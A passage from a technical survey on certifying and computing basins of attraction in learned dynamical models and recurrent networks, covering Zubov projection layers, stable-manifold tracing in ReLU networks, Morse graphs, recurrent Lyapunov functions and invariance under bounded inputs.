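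A small $\alpha$ makes the change on the boundary small, but it doesn't help outside, where the model has to attract states that actually diverge. Alternatively, $V$ could become infinitely steep at the boundary, as the untransformed Zubov function does, but a network with finite weights can't reproduce that.

### A projection whose basin is exact

Harting and colleagues solve this by letting $V$ rise outside the basin. Their layer removes the entire component of the proposed velocity $\hat f_0$ along the gradient and replaces it with a prescribed one:

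$$f = \hat f_0 - n\,n^\top \hat f_0 - n\,\omega\,(1 - V^2), \qquad n = \frac{\nabla V}{\|\nabla V\|}.$$

A third network supplies $\omega$, which is positive everywhere except at the origin, where it is zero. Multiplying by the gradient gives

$$\nabla V^\top f = -\|\nabla V\|\,\omega\,(1 - V^2),$$

a form of the Zubov equation. $V$ falls wherever it is below 1, stays constant where it equals 1, and rises where it is above 1. The surface $V = 1$ is therefore a barrier that no trajectory crosses, and the basin of the origin is exactly the set where $V < 1$.

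The example $\dot x = -x + x^3$ fits this form exactly, with $V = x^2$ and $\omega = |x|/(1 + x^2)$. In higher dimensions $\hat f_0$ determines how the state moves along the level sets, but it has no effect here because such motion is impossible in one dimension.

The origin needs care because the unit vector $n$ points in a different direction on each side of it. If $\omega$ stayed above some positive number near the origin, the velocity would jump there. Harting and colleagues therefore require the following:

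1. The proposed velocity $\hat f_0$ is zero at the origin, and the gradient of $V$ is zero only there.
2. $\hat f_0$, $\omega$ and the gradient of $V$ are locally Lipschitz, so none of them changes infinitely fast.
3. Near the origin, $\|\hat f_0\|$ and $\omega$ are at most a constant times $\|\nabla V\|$.

Under these conditions the velocity is locally Lipschitz, so each state has a unique trajectory. Manek and Kolter's layer doesn't require the proposed velocity to be zero at the origin, so its corrected velocity can jump there. For example, if $\hat f = 1$ and $V = x^2$, a state just below zero moves at speed 1 and a state just above zero barely moves.

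To meet the conditions, Harting and colleagues set $V = \tfrac12\|g(x) - g(0)\|^2$, where $g$ is a network that can shrink or stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. The level sets of $V$ can then be nonconvex, but its gradient is zero only at the origin.

### How much the layer can represent

Harting and colleagues also prove a universal approximation theorem. The system must be continuously differentiable, and three times continuously differentiable near the origin, and every eigenvalue of its linearization at the origin must have negative real part. The layer can then match the true velocity to within any chosen error on any closed, bounded part of the true basin with the origin in its interior, provided the networks for $\hat f_0$, $V$ and $\omega$ can approximate their targets.

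The proof constructs these targets, using the hyperbolic tangent of the integrated squared distance along the true trajectory for $V$ and $\|x\|^2/\|\nabla V\|$ for $\omega$. It then bounds the error of the layer by the errors of the three networks. The term that needs care is the difference between the learned and true directions $n$, which can be large near the origin. The bound still holds because the true velocity shrinks there at least as fast as the gradient of $V$.

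The theorem doesn't yet fully cover the trained networks. The network for $\hat f_0$ can approximate any suitable target, but it is not yet known whether the designs for $V$ and $\omega$ can.

Training uses only recorded trajectories. One part of the loss compares predicted and recorded trajectories from states where $V < 1$. Another part lowers $V$ at states outside the model's basin whose recorded trajectories enter it, and a third raises $V$ at states inside the basin whose recorded trajectories leave it.

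The experiments use the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, at two values of its parameter $\mu$, and the two-machine power system. Both systems have two state variables. The first comparison is with a sixth-degree sum-of-squares certificate. The table's figures for the share of the basin found are calculated from the published precision and F1 scores.

| System | Basin found, Zubov layer | Basin found, sum of squares | Claimed states that converge, Zubov layer | Claimed states that converge, sum of squares |
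|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, $\mu = 1$ | 97% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Van der Pol, $\mu = 3$ | 94% | 51% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Two-machine system | 94% | 11% | 96.7% | 100% |

Unlike the layer, the sum-of-squares method needs the system's equations. But only the sum-of-squares method is meant to prove a region of attraction for the original system. Even then, it used a polynomial approximation of the equations for the two-machine system.

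The second comparison measures the relative error of predicted trajectories. The baselines are Manek and Kolter's layer and a port-Hamiltonian network, which derives the motion from a learned energy that friction dissipates.

| System | Measure | Zubov layer | Global projection | Port-Hamiltonian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, $\mu = 1$ | Mean | 0.018 | 0.603 | 2.920 |
| Van der Pol, $\mu = 3$ | Median | 0.078 | 0.653 | 5.712 |
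| Van der Pol, $\mu = 3$ | Mean | 0.524 | 0.571 | 22.243 |
| Two-machine system | Median | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Two-machine system | Mean | 0.162 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

The Van der Pol results support the boundary argument, although at $\mu = 3$ the layer's mean error is far above its median, so it models some trajectories badly. On the two-machine system, both baselines have a lower mean error than the layer. Harting and colleagues explain that a small change to this system's velocities makes it globally stable, so a globally stable model loses little accuracy.

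### What is exact and what is learned

The set $V < 1$ is exactly the basin of the learned model, with no sampling error and no excluded neighborhood of the origin. How well it matches the original system's basin has to be tested. In the two-machine system, about one in thirty of the test states with $V < 1$ did not converge under the true equations, and the model gives no way to identify those states. If the equations are available, the learned $V$ can be used as a candidate for the verifiers in the previous section. The learned model's exact basin is the relevant one when the network is itself the system in use, as with a network that stores a memory.

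Even then, the result applies to a differential equation, which a computer simulates in finite steps. Let $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $\omega = \|x\|/(1 + \|x\|^2)$, and let $\hat f_0$ rotate the state at one radian per second. The basin is the open disc of radius 1. If a program moves the state in straight steps of 0.1 seconds, each step slightly overshoots the true path, and the simulated basin has a radius of only about 0.975.

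A recurrent network has no such gap, because its steps define the system, but it needs a discrete version of the layer. One possible construction uses an invertible network $g$ with $g(0) = 0$ and sets $V = \|g(x)\|^2$. Another network chooses a unit vector $d(x)$, and the next state is

$$x^+ = g^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{V(x)}\,\big(1 + V(x)\big)\,d(x)\right).$$

Then $V(x^+) = \tfrac14 V(x)\,(1 + V(x))^2$, which is smaller than $V(x)$ when $0 < V(x) < 1$ and larger when $V(x) > 1$. The basin is again exactly the set where $V < 1$. With one neuron, $g(x) = x$ and $d(x)$ equal to the sign of $x$, the update is the earlier map $x^+ = 0.5x + 0.5x^3$. The construction determines the basin, but it does not show how well such a network would learn, and each step requires inverting $g$.

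### Several attractors

Harting and colleagues leave systems with several equilibria to future work. Their layer can't simply use a $V$ with two minima, because a smooth function that grows in every direction and has two separate minima also has a point between them where its gradient vanishes, and the direction $n$ is undefined at that point.

*Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) extends the projection from a single point to an attracting set, such as a cycle, but all trajectories still converge to that one set. *Structure- and Stability-Preserving Learning of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nghiem, 2026) allows several separate equilibria if their positions are known in advance. It multiplies a positive network by a factor that is zero at the listed equilibria and one outside small balls around them, so the learned energy has a minimum at each equilibrium.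 The method was tested on a double pendulum with nine listed equilibria. In a test where the true pendulum came to rest after one full turn of both joints, the model ended in the right place, while a model with a convex energy returned to the origin.

Their guaranteed regions are small. Each lies within a ball around its equilibrium. In the pendulum test, this ball has radius 0.5, while neighboring equilibria are about 6.3 apart. Their theorem guarantees convergence only if friction acts on every coordinate. In the pendulum it acts only on the momenta, so the theorem shows that each equilibrium is stable but not that nearby trajectories converge to it.

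*Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) writes the velocity as $f(x)\,(x - g(x,u))$ with $f(x) < 0$, so the state always moves toward a learned target $g$. This form can represent several attractors, but it guarantees little unless $g$ is restricted, since even the unstable system $\dot x = x$ has this form with $f = -1$ and $g = 2x$. If $g$ is bounded and $f$ stays below a negative constant, all trajectories remain bounded, but the basins are still unknown.

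Other methods use the training loss to shape the basins. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) trains image classifiers that have a separate basin for each class, with a loss based on the Zubov equation that pushes each prescribed region toward the true basin. *Multi-CONDOR* (Di Marzo, Ramírez Montero and colleagues, 2026) trains robot motions with two or three possible goals. An encoder maps the robot's state to a space where simple reference dynamics have one attractor per goal. The paper proves that if the encoded motion matches the reference exactly, every trajectory converges to a state that the encoder maps to a fixed point of the reference dynamics. These include the goals and unstable points between them. Training only encourages the match, so the proof doesn't apply to the trained network.

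They tested the method by simulating motions from a grid of 256 starting states for each task and each of five training runs. A motion failed if it ended farther from every goal than about 1% of the workspace's width. None failed in 3,840 simulations with two goals and 5,120 with three. StableNODE, an earlier method that corrects the velocity whenever a learned $V$ with several minima would not decrease fast enough, failed in 0.31% of cases with two goals and 7.29% with three. It created extra attractors away from the goals, because making $V$ decrease doesn't control where its minima are. StableNODE was therefore less reliable here, even though it enforces the decrease as a hard constraint and the other method doesn't.

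## Computing basin boundaries and sampling trajectories

A certified region does not show what happens outside it. For the neuron $x^+ = \tanh(2x)$, the curvature bound certifies pushes toward zero of up to about 0.54, but the state returns to the attractor after any such push smaller than 0.9575. People who use trained networks to model brain circuits usually care more about the larger number, as well as how many attractors exist and which one lies closest to a border. For this purpose, seeing the shape of the whole basin is worth giving up a proof about part of it. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle et al., 2025) computes the basin borders themselves.

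### Why saddles mark the borders

A trajectory that starts exactly on the border between two basins stays on the border and usually converges to a saddle there. The saddle's stable manifold is the set of all states that converge to it. Near the saddle, this manifold is almost flat and follows the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, but it bends farther away.

A surface that divides an $n$-dimensional space in two needs $n-1$ dimensions, so a saddle's stable manifold can do this only if the saddle has exactly one unstable direction. Sixteen saddles in Sussillo and Barak's 1000-neuron memory network meet this condition. The two points with four unstable directions have stable manifolds of only 996 dimensions, too few to divide the space. For a single neuron, $n-1$ is zero, and the boundary is the unstable point at 0.

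The saddle can also be a cycle. In two of Eisenmann and colleagues' two-dimensional test maps, the stable manifold of a saddle cycle encloses the basin of a fixed point. The cycle has period 3 in one map and period 4 in the other. Simulations from a grid of starting states gave the same basins.

### Following a border through a piecewise-linear network

The method covers networks of the form

$$z^+ = Az + W\max(0, z) + h$$

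and some close relatives. Wherever the same neurons are positive, the update is linear, $z^+ = (A + WD)z + h$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive neuron and a 0 for the others. The algorithm builds the stable manifold one linear region at a time.

1. Find the saddles. In each region a fixed point solves a system of linear equations, and the solution counts only if it lies in that region. An earlier algorithm from the same group, SCYFI, searches for such points and for cycles.
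2. In the saddle's own region, compute the eigenvectors with eigenvalues inside the unit circle. They span the first piece of the manifold.
3. Sample points on this piece and run the network backward until they enter other regions.
4. In each new region, fit a flat or curved piece through the points that arrived there.
5. Repeat from the new pieces until no new regions appear or a set number of rounds is over.

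Running the network backward is awkward because the matrix to invert depends on which region the earlier state was in, and that state is unknown. The algorithm first guesses that the earlier state was in the same region as the current one, inverts that region's matrix, and runs one step forward to check. If the check fails, it tries the region where the guessed state landed, then regions that worked before, and finally regions that differ from the guess in one neuron, two neurons and so on.

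A small network with two hidden coordinates and three ReLUs shows these steps:

$$x^+ = g(x) + \max(0, y-1), \qquad y^+ = 0.5y,$$

$$g(x) = 2x - 1.5\max(0, x-3) + 1.5\max(0, -x-3).$$

The map has attractors at $(9,0)$ and $(-9,0)$ and a saddle at the origin with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. Where $y \le 1$, the border between the two basins is the line $x = 0$. Stepping backward from border points extends it. From $(0, 0.8)$, the matrix for $y \le 1$ gives $(0, 1.6)$, which is outside that region and maps forward to $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead of $(0, 0.8)$. The matrix for $y > 1$ gives $(-0.3, 1.6)$, which does map forward to $(0, 0.8)$ and is therefore on the border. Repeating this from other border points gives the rest of the line $x = -(y-1)/2$.

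That line is the border only up to $y = 2$. States with $y$ between 2 and 4 need two steps to reach the saddle's region, and for them the border is $x = -(5y-6)/8$. The border bends again at $y = 4$, 8 and every further doubling, even though the network's rule for $y$ doesn't change there. The true manifold of a piecewise-linear network consists of flat pieces like these, sometimes so many that it looks curved.

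The main version of the algorithm fits one piece per region and doesn't return to a region it has already visited. On this network it would extend the line $x = -(y-1)/2$ upward and put the border at $-1.5$ when $y = 4$, where the true value is $-1.75$. The state $(-1.6, 4)$ would fall on the wrong side, since its trajectory runs through $(-0.2, 2)$ and $(0.6, 1)$ and ends at $(9, 0)$. Eisenmann and colleagues also give a slower fallback, which follows many trajectories and can fit several pieces in one region.

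### What the computed borders show

Eisenmann and colleagues trained networks on four systems and computed the stable manifold of a saddle in each.

| Training data | Hidden state dimension | ReLUs | What the manifold separates | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 10 | Two resting positions | 0.97 |
| Model of a two-way decision | 15 | 6 | The two choices | 0.95 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 20 | No basins, since the only attractor is chaotic | 0.78 |
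| Voltage recording from a cortical neuron | 25 | 6 | Rest and repeated spiking | 0.76 |

In the decision network, the two attractors lie 0.34 and 0.32 from the border, so the two choices are about equally easy to overturn. In the network trained on the cortical neuron, spiking is a cycle of 38 states. The resting state is 1.2 from the border, while the cycle is 2.3 away at its closest. In the model, a resting cell therefore needs a smaller push to start spiking than a spiking cell needs to fall silent. The Lorenz network's manifolds closely match those computed from the original equations, although its training data came only from the attractor.

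The quality score is a limited test of whether the sampled manifold states lie on the true stable manifold. For a state $x_0$, let $\delta$ be the smallest squared distance to the saddle along its trajectory, divided by the squared distance at the start. States on the true stable manifold converge to the saddle, so their $\delta$ is close to zero. The score is the share of randomly chosen states whose $\delta$ exceeds that of every sampled manifold state, minus the median $\delta$ of the sampled manifold states. A perfect score is 1.

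The two lowest scores have different causes. In the Lorenz network, the median $\delta$ on the computed manifold is 0.12, so a typical state there gets only to within about a third of its starting distance from the saddle. In the cortical network, the median is almost zero, but a few manifold states have high $\delta$, which raises the threshold for the random states. Eisenmann and colleagues blame rounding errors, which grow along the unstable direction during a slow approach to the saddle. Neither score measures how far the computed border is from the true one, or whether a piece is missing. A more direct test would start one simulation on each side of a border point and check that they end at different attractors.

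The method takes little compute when the network has few ReLUs. The decision and cortical networks apply the ReLU to only six coordinates, which gives 64 linear regions, whereas 25 ReLUs would give about 34 million. Run time hardly grew with the size of the hidden state when the number of regions stayed fixed. In the worst case, run time doubles with each added ReLU, but it stayed nearly constant when the algorithm followed the manifold only through regions that the data visited.

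### Why a computed border is not a certificate

If the search misses a saddle, the computed border lacks a piece, and the distance from an attractor to the border comes out too large. This error is dangerous because the attractor then seems to tolerate larger pushes than it does. A certified region can only give too low an estimate of the push the attractor tolerates.

Sampling can also miss pieces. Eisenmann and colleagues choose enough sample points to probably reach every neighboring region, and suggest adding more until the number of regions found stops growing, but neither rule guarantees that every region is found.

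The method also assumes that the network is invertible, meaning that every state has exactly one predecessor. Otherwise the stable manifold can consist of disconnected pieces, and following it outward from the saddle finds only the piece containing the saddle. The justification is that the networks model physical systems, whose equations can run backward. But the common form $x^+ = \max(0, Wx + b)$ is never invertible, because each neuron outputs zero for every negative input.

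For the networks it covers, the training loss can encourage invertibility. A piecewise-linear map is invertible if the determinants of its matrices in neighboring regions have the same sign, so Eisenmann and colleagues add a penalty for negative determinants. Applying the penalty to 1% of the regions made nearly all regions meet this condition. It also sped up training on ten damped oscillators and made no significant difference on the Lorenz system. They used it for the decision and cortical networks but not for the other two.

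Finally, some basin boundaries are fractal, and no finite set of flat or curved pieces can describe them. Flynn, Tsachouridis and Amann (2023), in *Seeing double with a multifunctional reservoir computer*, found such boundaries in a continuous-time recurrent network of 1000 neurons in which only the output weights were trained. The network had to reproduce two motions around the same circle, one in each direction. It reproduced both only when the spectral radius (largest absolute eigenvalue) of its internal weight matrix was between 1.1 and 1.4. At 0.3 and 0.4 it reproduced neither, and its only attractors were four fixed points whose basins interlocked in a fractal pattern near the origin.

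When the border between basins is fractal, measuring a state more precisely does much less to determine which attractor it will reach. If the border has dimension $d$ in an $n$-dimensional space, the share of states within $\varepsilon$ of it scales as $\varepsilon^{n-d}$. For a smooth border the exponent is 1, so halving the measurement error halves the share of states whose final attractor is uncertain. With an exponent of 0.1, halving that share requires an error about a thousand times smaller. Even then, a certified region around an attractor remains valid, because it lies strictly inside that attractor's basin.

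Flynn and colleagues also found attractors that they had not trained the network to produce. At a spectral radius of 0.9, the network reproduced one of the two circles but also had an unrelated cycle and a motion that never exactly repeats. They could map the basins only in a two-dimensional projection, by holding the input at each point of a plane until the network settled, then letting it run freely. Mapping all 1000 dimensions would have taken too much computation, so their maps may miss other attractors.

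### Estimating the size of a basin

Random sampling can estimate the share of a given box that belongs to the basin with little computation. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada, 2026) estimates this share from 20,000 random starting states by counting those that are within 0.05 of the attractor after 50 units of time. The standard error is at most 0.35 percentage points, regardless of dimension. The same statistics apply to the 4096-neuron core that Hannagan restarted 3456 times. If those restarts were independent draws, fewer than 0.09% of starts drawn in the same way lead to another attractor, with 95% confidence.

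The fraction of a box that a basin fills is a poor guide to safety when the hidden state is large. A basin that is 10% narrower than the box in each of 100 directions fills 0.003% of it, though it tolerates perturbations almost as large as a basin that fills the whole box would. A basin that fills 99.9% of a box may have a boundary very close to the attractor on one side.

### Morse graphs

A Morse graph covers the state space without a list of saddles. The method divides a box into cells and finds which cells a trajectory can reach from each cell. It then merges any cells that can reach one another into a single node. Nodes that cannot reach any other node contain the attractors.

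For the neuron $\tanh(2x)$, five cells and two network steps at a time are enough to see the idea.

| Starting cell | Where its states are after two steps | Cells they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.641 to 0.641 | All five |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.641 to 0.931 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.931 to 0.959 | 0.6 to 1 |

The two negative cells mirror the positive ones. Every state from 0.2 to 1 ends up in the last cell, which lies inside the interval that the linearization certifies, so they all provably converge to 0.9575. The middle cell can reach both attractors, so it stays undecided. Smaller cells would narrow the undecided region but never remove it, since one cell always contains the basin boundary.

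This works as a proof only if the computed ranges contain every possible next state. It also becomes impossible in high dimensions, because 100 cells per axis make a million cells in three dimensions and $10^{50}$ in 25. *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compresses the system before building the graph. It takes video of a simulated robot, reduces each frame to a black-and-white silhouette, and trains an encoder that turns a short run of frames into two or three numbers. Another network learns how these numbers change over time, and the Morse graph describes that network. An earlier method, MORALS, did the same from the robot's exact state.

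To find which cells each cell can lead to, V-MORALS runs the learned network for 12 steps from the cell's corners and draws a ball around each result. The ball's radius depends on a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much the map can stretch distances. For a rigorous result, the radius must account for stretching over all 12 steps. If one step can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, 12 steps can stretch them by a factor of about 130, and the balls would cover the whole latent space unless the cells were tiny.

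The paper describes its regions of attraction as a formal guarantee, but its rule is too weak for that. The rule assigns a cell to an attractor if some path in the graph leads from the cell to the attractor. In the example, this puts the middle cell in both regions. A guarantee would require every path from the cell to end at the attractor. Aladin and colleagues also used the graph to predict from the opening frames whether a controller would succeed, and some of these predictions failed in the tests.

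| Task | Precision, 2 latent dimensions | Recall, 2 latent dimensions | Precision, 3 latent dimensions | Recall, 3 latent dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing up | 91% | 38% | 100% | 73% |
| Cart and pole, linear controller | 29% | 30% | 100% | 68% |
| Cart and pole, learned controller | 73% | 14% | 99% | 73% |
| Acrobot | 100% | 49% | 97% | 70% |
| Pendulum | 41% | 88% | 100% | 47% |

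Precision is the share of predicted successes that succeeded, and recall is the share of actual successes that the method predicted. With two latent dimensions, seven in ten predicted successes of the linear cart-and-pole controller were failures. Adding a third dimension nearly eliminated these false predictions, but the method still missed between a quarter and half of the actual successes. On the humanoid task with three dimensions, noisy images lowered the F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.84 to 0.30. Part of the error comes from the compression, since a correct graph of the learned network can still give wrong predictions about the robot.

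### Sets that trajectories return to

Sampled trajectories can also support a proof if there is a bound on how much the map stretches distances. This line of work replaces invariance with a weaker property, recurrence. A set is recurrent if every trajectory that starts in it keeps returning to it, however far it goes in between. The two-by-two Jacobian from earlier moves $(0,1)$ to $(3, 0.1)$, so the unit disc is not invariant. But two steps bring every state of the disc back into it, so the disc is recurrent.

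Shen, Bichuch and Mallada (2022) prove in *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* that a closed, bounded set containing a stable fixed point is recurrent if and only if it lies in that point's basin, provided that no trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to any other state in the set, including its edge. The set need not have a particular shape, whereas slightly altering an invariant set usually makes it no longer invariant.

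Their algorithm starts with a large ball, simulates trajectories from random states in it, and shrinks the ball whenever a trajectory fails to return within $k$ steps. If the ball becomes too small, it doubles $k$ and starts again. With a starting radius of 1, cuts of at least 0.01 and a required $k$ of 64, it encounters at most 600 failures. But the algorithm can't detect when it has found the last failure, so the final ball lies in the basin with probability one only in the limit of infinite sampling.

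### Recurrent Lyapunov functions

Siegelmann and colleagues turn recurrence into a certificate. A recurrent Lyapunov function has to be lower at some moment within a fixed time than it was at the start, and may rise in between. They work with differential equations, but their argument for convergence carries over to a recurrent network. Let $f$ be continuous, let $x^*$ be a fixed point that attracts all nearby states, and let $S$ be a closed, bounded set containing $x^*$. Suppose that for every other $x$ in $S$ there is a $k \le m$ with

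$$f^k(x) \in S \quad\text{and}\quad V(f^k(x)) < V(x),$$

where $V$ is continuous. Then every trajectory that starts in $S$ converges to $x^*$.

**Proof.** A trajectory that reaches $x^*$ has converged. Any other trajectory returns to $S$ at least every $m$ steps, so it stays bounded. Let $\Omega$ be the set of states that it approaches arbitrarily closely again and again. The map $f$ sends $\Omega$ into itself, and $\Omega$ shares at least one state with $S$. Among the shared states, pick one where $V$ is smallest. If it were not $x^*$, a later state on its trajectory would also be in both sets and have a smaller $V$, which is impossible. So the original trajectory comes arbitrarily close to $x^*$, which then attracts it. ∎

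The averaging condition of Long and colleagues implies this one, as long as the return lands in $S$, because an average can't be below $V(x)$ unless at least one of the averaged values is. This weaker condition allows a very simple $V$. Siegelmann and colleagues prove that if a fixed point attracts every state in $S$ exponentially fast, distance to it is a recurrent Lyapunov function, given enough time. For the two-by-two Jacobian, two steps are enough, while averaging the squared distance takes ten.

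### One trajectory for a whole ball of states

No search for $V$ is needed, so what remains is to check the condition at every state. Suppose that one step of $f$ stretches distances by at most a factor $\ell$. If a single simulated trajectory satisfies

$$\|f^k(x) - x^*\| + \ell^k r < \|x - x^*\| - r,$$

then every state within $r$ of $x$ is closer to $x^*$ after $k$ steps than it was at the start. When $S$ is a ball around $x^*$, the return to $S$ follows automatically.

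For the neuron $\tanh(2x)$, $\ell$ is 2. Starting from 0.1, the certified radius depends on how long the simulation runs.

| Steps | State reached from 0.1 | Distance to 0.9575 | Certified radius around 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.760 | 0.0324 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.582 | 0.0550 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.322 | 0.0595 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.103 | 0.0443 |

Simulating more steps brings the trajectory closer to the attractor, but the allowance for stretching doubles with each step. Three steps work best here and cover the states from about 0.041 to 0.159. Requiring instead that the whole ball land in the interval certified by the linearization gives a radius of only about 0.027.

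No such ball can contain the fixed point, since $r$ must be smaller than the distance to it. The balls have to shrink in proportion to that distance, and the method stops at some small radius $\varepsilon$. As with the other verifiers, a certified ellipsoid has to cover the remaining region around the fixed point.

Siegelmann and colleagues count the trajectories needed to cover a ball of radius $R$. In continuous time, two trajectories separate at most by a factor $e^{Lt}$, where $L$ is a one-sided Lipschitz constant. If the system converges at rate $\lambda$ with an initial overshoot of at most a factor $C$, and the aim is to certify a slower rate $\alpha$, then in $d$ dimensions at most

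$$\ln\!\Big(\frac R\varepsilon\Big)\,3^{d+1}\,\frac{d\,e}{\beta}\,(2 + C_\beta)^{d/\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda - \alpha}{\lambda + L}, \quad C_\beta = C^{(1-\beta)/\beta},$$

trajectories are enough, for $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A smaller $\varepsilon$ costs little, because it enters only through a logarithm. Each added dimension multiplies the bound by at least 9, and certifying a rate close to the true one makes $\beta$ small and the bound enormous. In practice the program starts from layers of cubes that triple in size outward and splits those that fail. One layer has 8 cubes in two dimensions, 728 in six and about 850 billion in 25.

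### Tests against sums of squares and simulation

The trajectory method was compared with SOSTOOLS, a sum-of-squares program, on randomly generated systems with quadratic terms. Both had to certify the fastest possible convergence over a fixed region, apart from a ball of radius 0.01 that the trajectory method leaves out. Larger random coefficients in the quadratic terms make the systems more nonlinear.

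| State dimension | Nonlinearity | Rate, trajectories | Rate, sum of squares | Time, trajectories | Time, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.422 | 0.360 | 8.3 s | 1.0 s |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.442 | 0.247 | 37.9 s | 1.1 s |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.336 | 0.223 | 102.6 s | 0.9 s |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.309 | 49.5 s | 54.9 s |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 88.4 s | 276.1 s |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.213 | 130.8 s | 632.6 s |

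The trajectory method certified a faster rate every time. It took much longer to run than the sum-of-squares method in two dimensions but less time in three, where the sum-of-squares program becomes large.

The method needs more than trajectories, because in these experiments $L$ was computed from the system's equations, using the Jacobian. For a trained recurrent network, the weights are known and give a value of $\ell$. The continuous-time version also ignores simulation error, but a network has none apart from rounding.

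The other test used the Kuramoto model, a set of coupled oscillators that tend to synchronize. The program had to find a region where states converge at a required rate. For systems with two to six state variables, the test compared the certified region with the basin estimated from the 20,000 random starts. The bound on $L$ for three oscillators is 13.3, so the program may have to treat a ball of states as 3.8 times as wide after only 0.1 units of time.

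Because the region isn't fixed in advance, the program also has to check that trajectories return to it. It grows a tentative region without this check, then makes one more pass to remove boxes whose trajectories don't return. That pass uses the region as it was before any removals, so a trajectory could pass the check by returning to a box that the same pass removes. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing would fix this.

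## Does a certificate survive changing inputs?

Nearly every certificate so far assumes a constant input. In use, a recurrent network receives a new input at each step, which changes the map and its basins. For the neuron $x^+ = \tanh(2x + v)$, the state 0.3 lies in the upper basin when $v = 0$ but in the lower one when $v = -0.4$.

An input can also carry the state over a boundary. If the neuron is at its attractor 0.9575 and receives $v = -2$ for one step, the next state is −0.085, and without further input it settles at −0.9575. A weaker input can have the same effect if it lasts longer. With $v = -0.6$, the state falls to 0.146 after 11 steps and would still return to 0.9575 if the input stopped, but a twelfth step takes it to −0.299.

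### A set that no allowed input can leave

When the input varies, there is usually no fixed point for the state to converge to, but it may still be possible to prove that the state stays in a region. A set $S$ of hidden states is forward-invariant for a set $U$ of inputs if $F(h,u)$ lies in $S$ for every $h$ in $S$ and every $u$ in $U$. By induction, a state that starts in $S$ then stays there under every sequence of inputs from $U$. If the network makes the same decision throughout $S$, no such sequence can change that decision.

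If the neuron's inputs satisfy $|v| \le r$, the interval from $a$ to 1 is forward-invariant exactly when $\tanh(2a - r) \ge a$, which means $r \le 2a - \operatorname{artanh}(a)$. The right side is largest at $a \approx 0.707$, where it is about 0.533. A state between 0.707 and 1 therefore stays in that range under any sequence of inputs up to about 0.533 in size. No positive interval is forward-invariant for larger $r$, because a constant input below about −0.533 leaves only the lower attractor.

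*The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) proves a general version. It assumes that, with a constant input, one step multiplies the distance to an attractor by at most $M < 1$ for every state within $\delta$ of it, and that varying the input moves the next state by at most $\gamma$. If $M\delta + \gamma \le \delta$, the ball of radius $\delta$ around the attractor is forward-invariant, and the distance to the attractor eventually falls to about $\gamma/(1-M)$ or less. Each such attractor therefore persists as a separate stable response under small enough input variations. The network's echo index is the number of stable responses to a given input sequence.

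The proof uses Euclidean distance, so it needs a Jacobian whose largest singular value is below 1. Most of the fixed points Hannagan found in the 4096-neuron core don't meet this requirement. The argument extends to any fixed point with a Schur-stable Jacobian if we measure distance with the linearization's quadratic Lyapunov function instead.

If every input is large and reaches every neuron, the neurons instead saturate, the map contracts everywhere, and only one response remains. For the single neuron this happens when $|v|$ always exceeds 2.88, because the map's slope is then below 1 at every state between −1 and 1.

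For input magnitudes between 0.533 and 2.88, the number of stable responses depends on the order of the inputs. The neuron has a single attractor under a constant input of 2 or of −2. But if the two inputs alternate, it has two stable responses, one alternating between −0.110 and 0.945 and the other between −0.945 and 0.110. The starting state determines which one it follows. Ashwin and Ceni (2023) warn in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* that combining maps that each have one attractor can create new attractors. Checking each input separately therefore doesn't show that the neuron has a single stable response when the inputs change.

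### An ellipsoid for all bounded inputs

Frank, Shakib and Staab (2026), in *Learning the dynamics of nonlinear systems with regional stability guarantees*, show how to find a forward-invariant ellipsoid by convex optimization. Their networks have the form

$$x^+ = Ax + Bu + B_w w, \qquad w = \mathrm{dz}(Cx + Du),$$

where $\mathrm{dz}$ is the part of a number that clipping to the interval from −1 to 1 cuts off. They choose a rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and look for a positive definite matrix $P$, a diagonal matrix $M$ with positive entries, a matrix $L$ with rows $\ell_i$, and a number $s$ such that

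$$\begin{pmatrix} -\alpha^2 P & 0 & PC^\top + L^\top & PA^\top \\ 0 & -I & D^\top & B^\top \\ CP + L & D & -2M & MB_w^\top \\ AP & B & B_w M & -P \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1/s^2 & \ell_i \\ \ell_i^\top & P \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Let $V(x) = x^\top P^{-1} x$. The second condition keeps the ellipsoid $V \le s^2$ inside the region where the sector condition on the clipped part holds, the same kind of condition that La Bella and colleagues used without inputs. Within that region, the first condition gives

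$$V(x^+) \le \alpha^2 V(x) + |u|^2.$$

If $V(x) \le s^2$ and every input satisfies $|u| \le \delta$, then $V(x^+) \le \alpha^2 s^2 + \delta^2$. The state therefore stays in the ellipsoid whenever

$$\delta^2 \le (1 - \alpha^2)\,s^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0.97$, the largest allowed input is about $0.24\,s$. Applying the inequality repeatedly also bounds the size of the state:

$$|x_k| \le \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}}\;\alpha^k |x_0| + \frac{\max_j |u_j|}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)\lambda_{\min}}},$$

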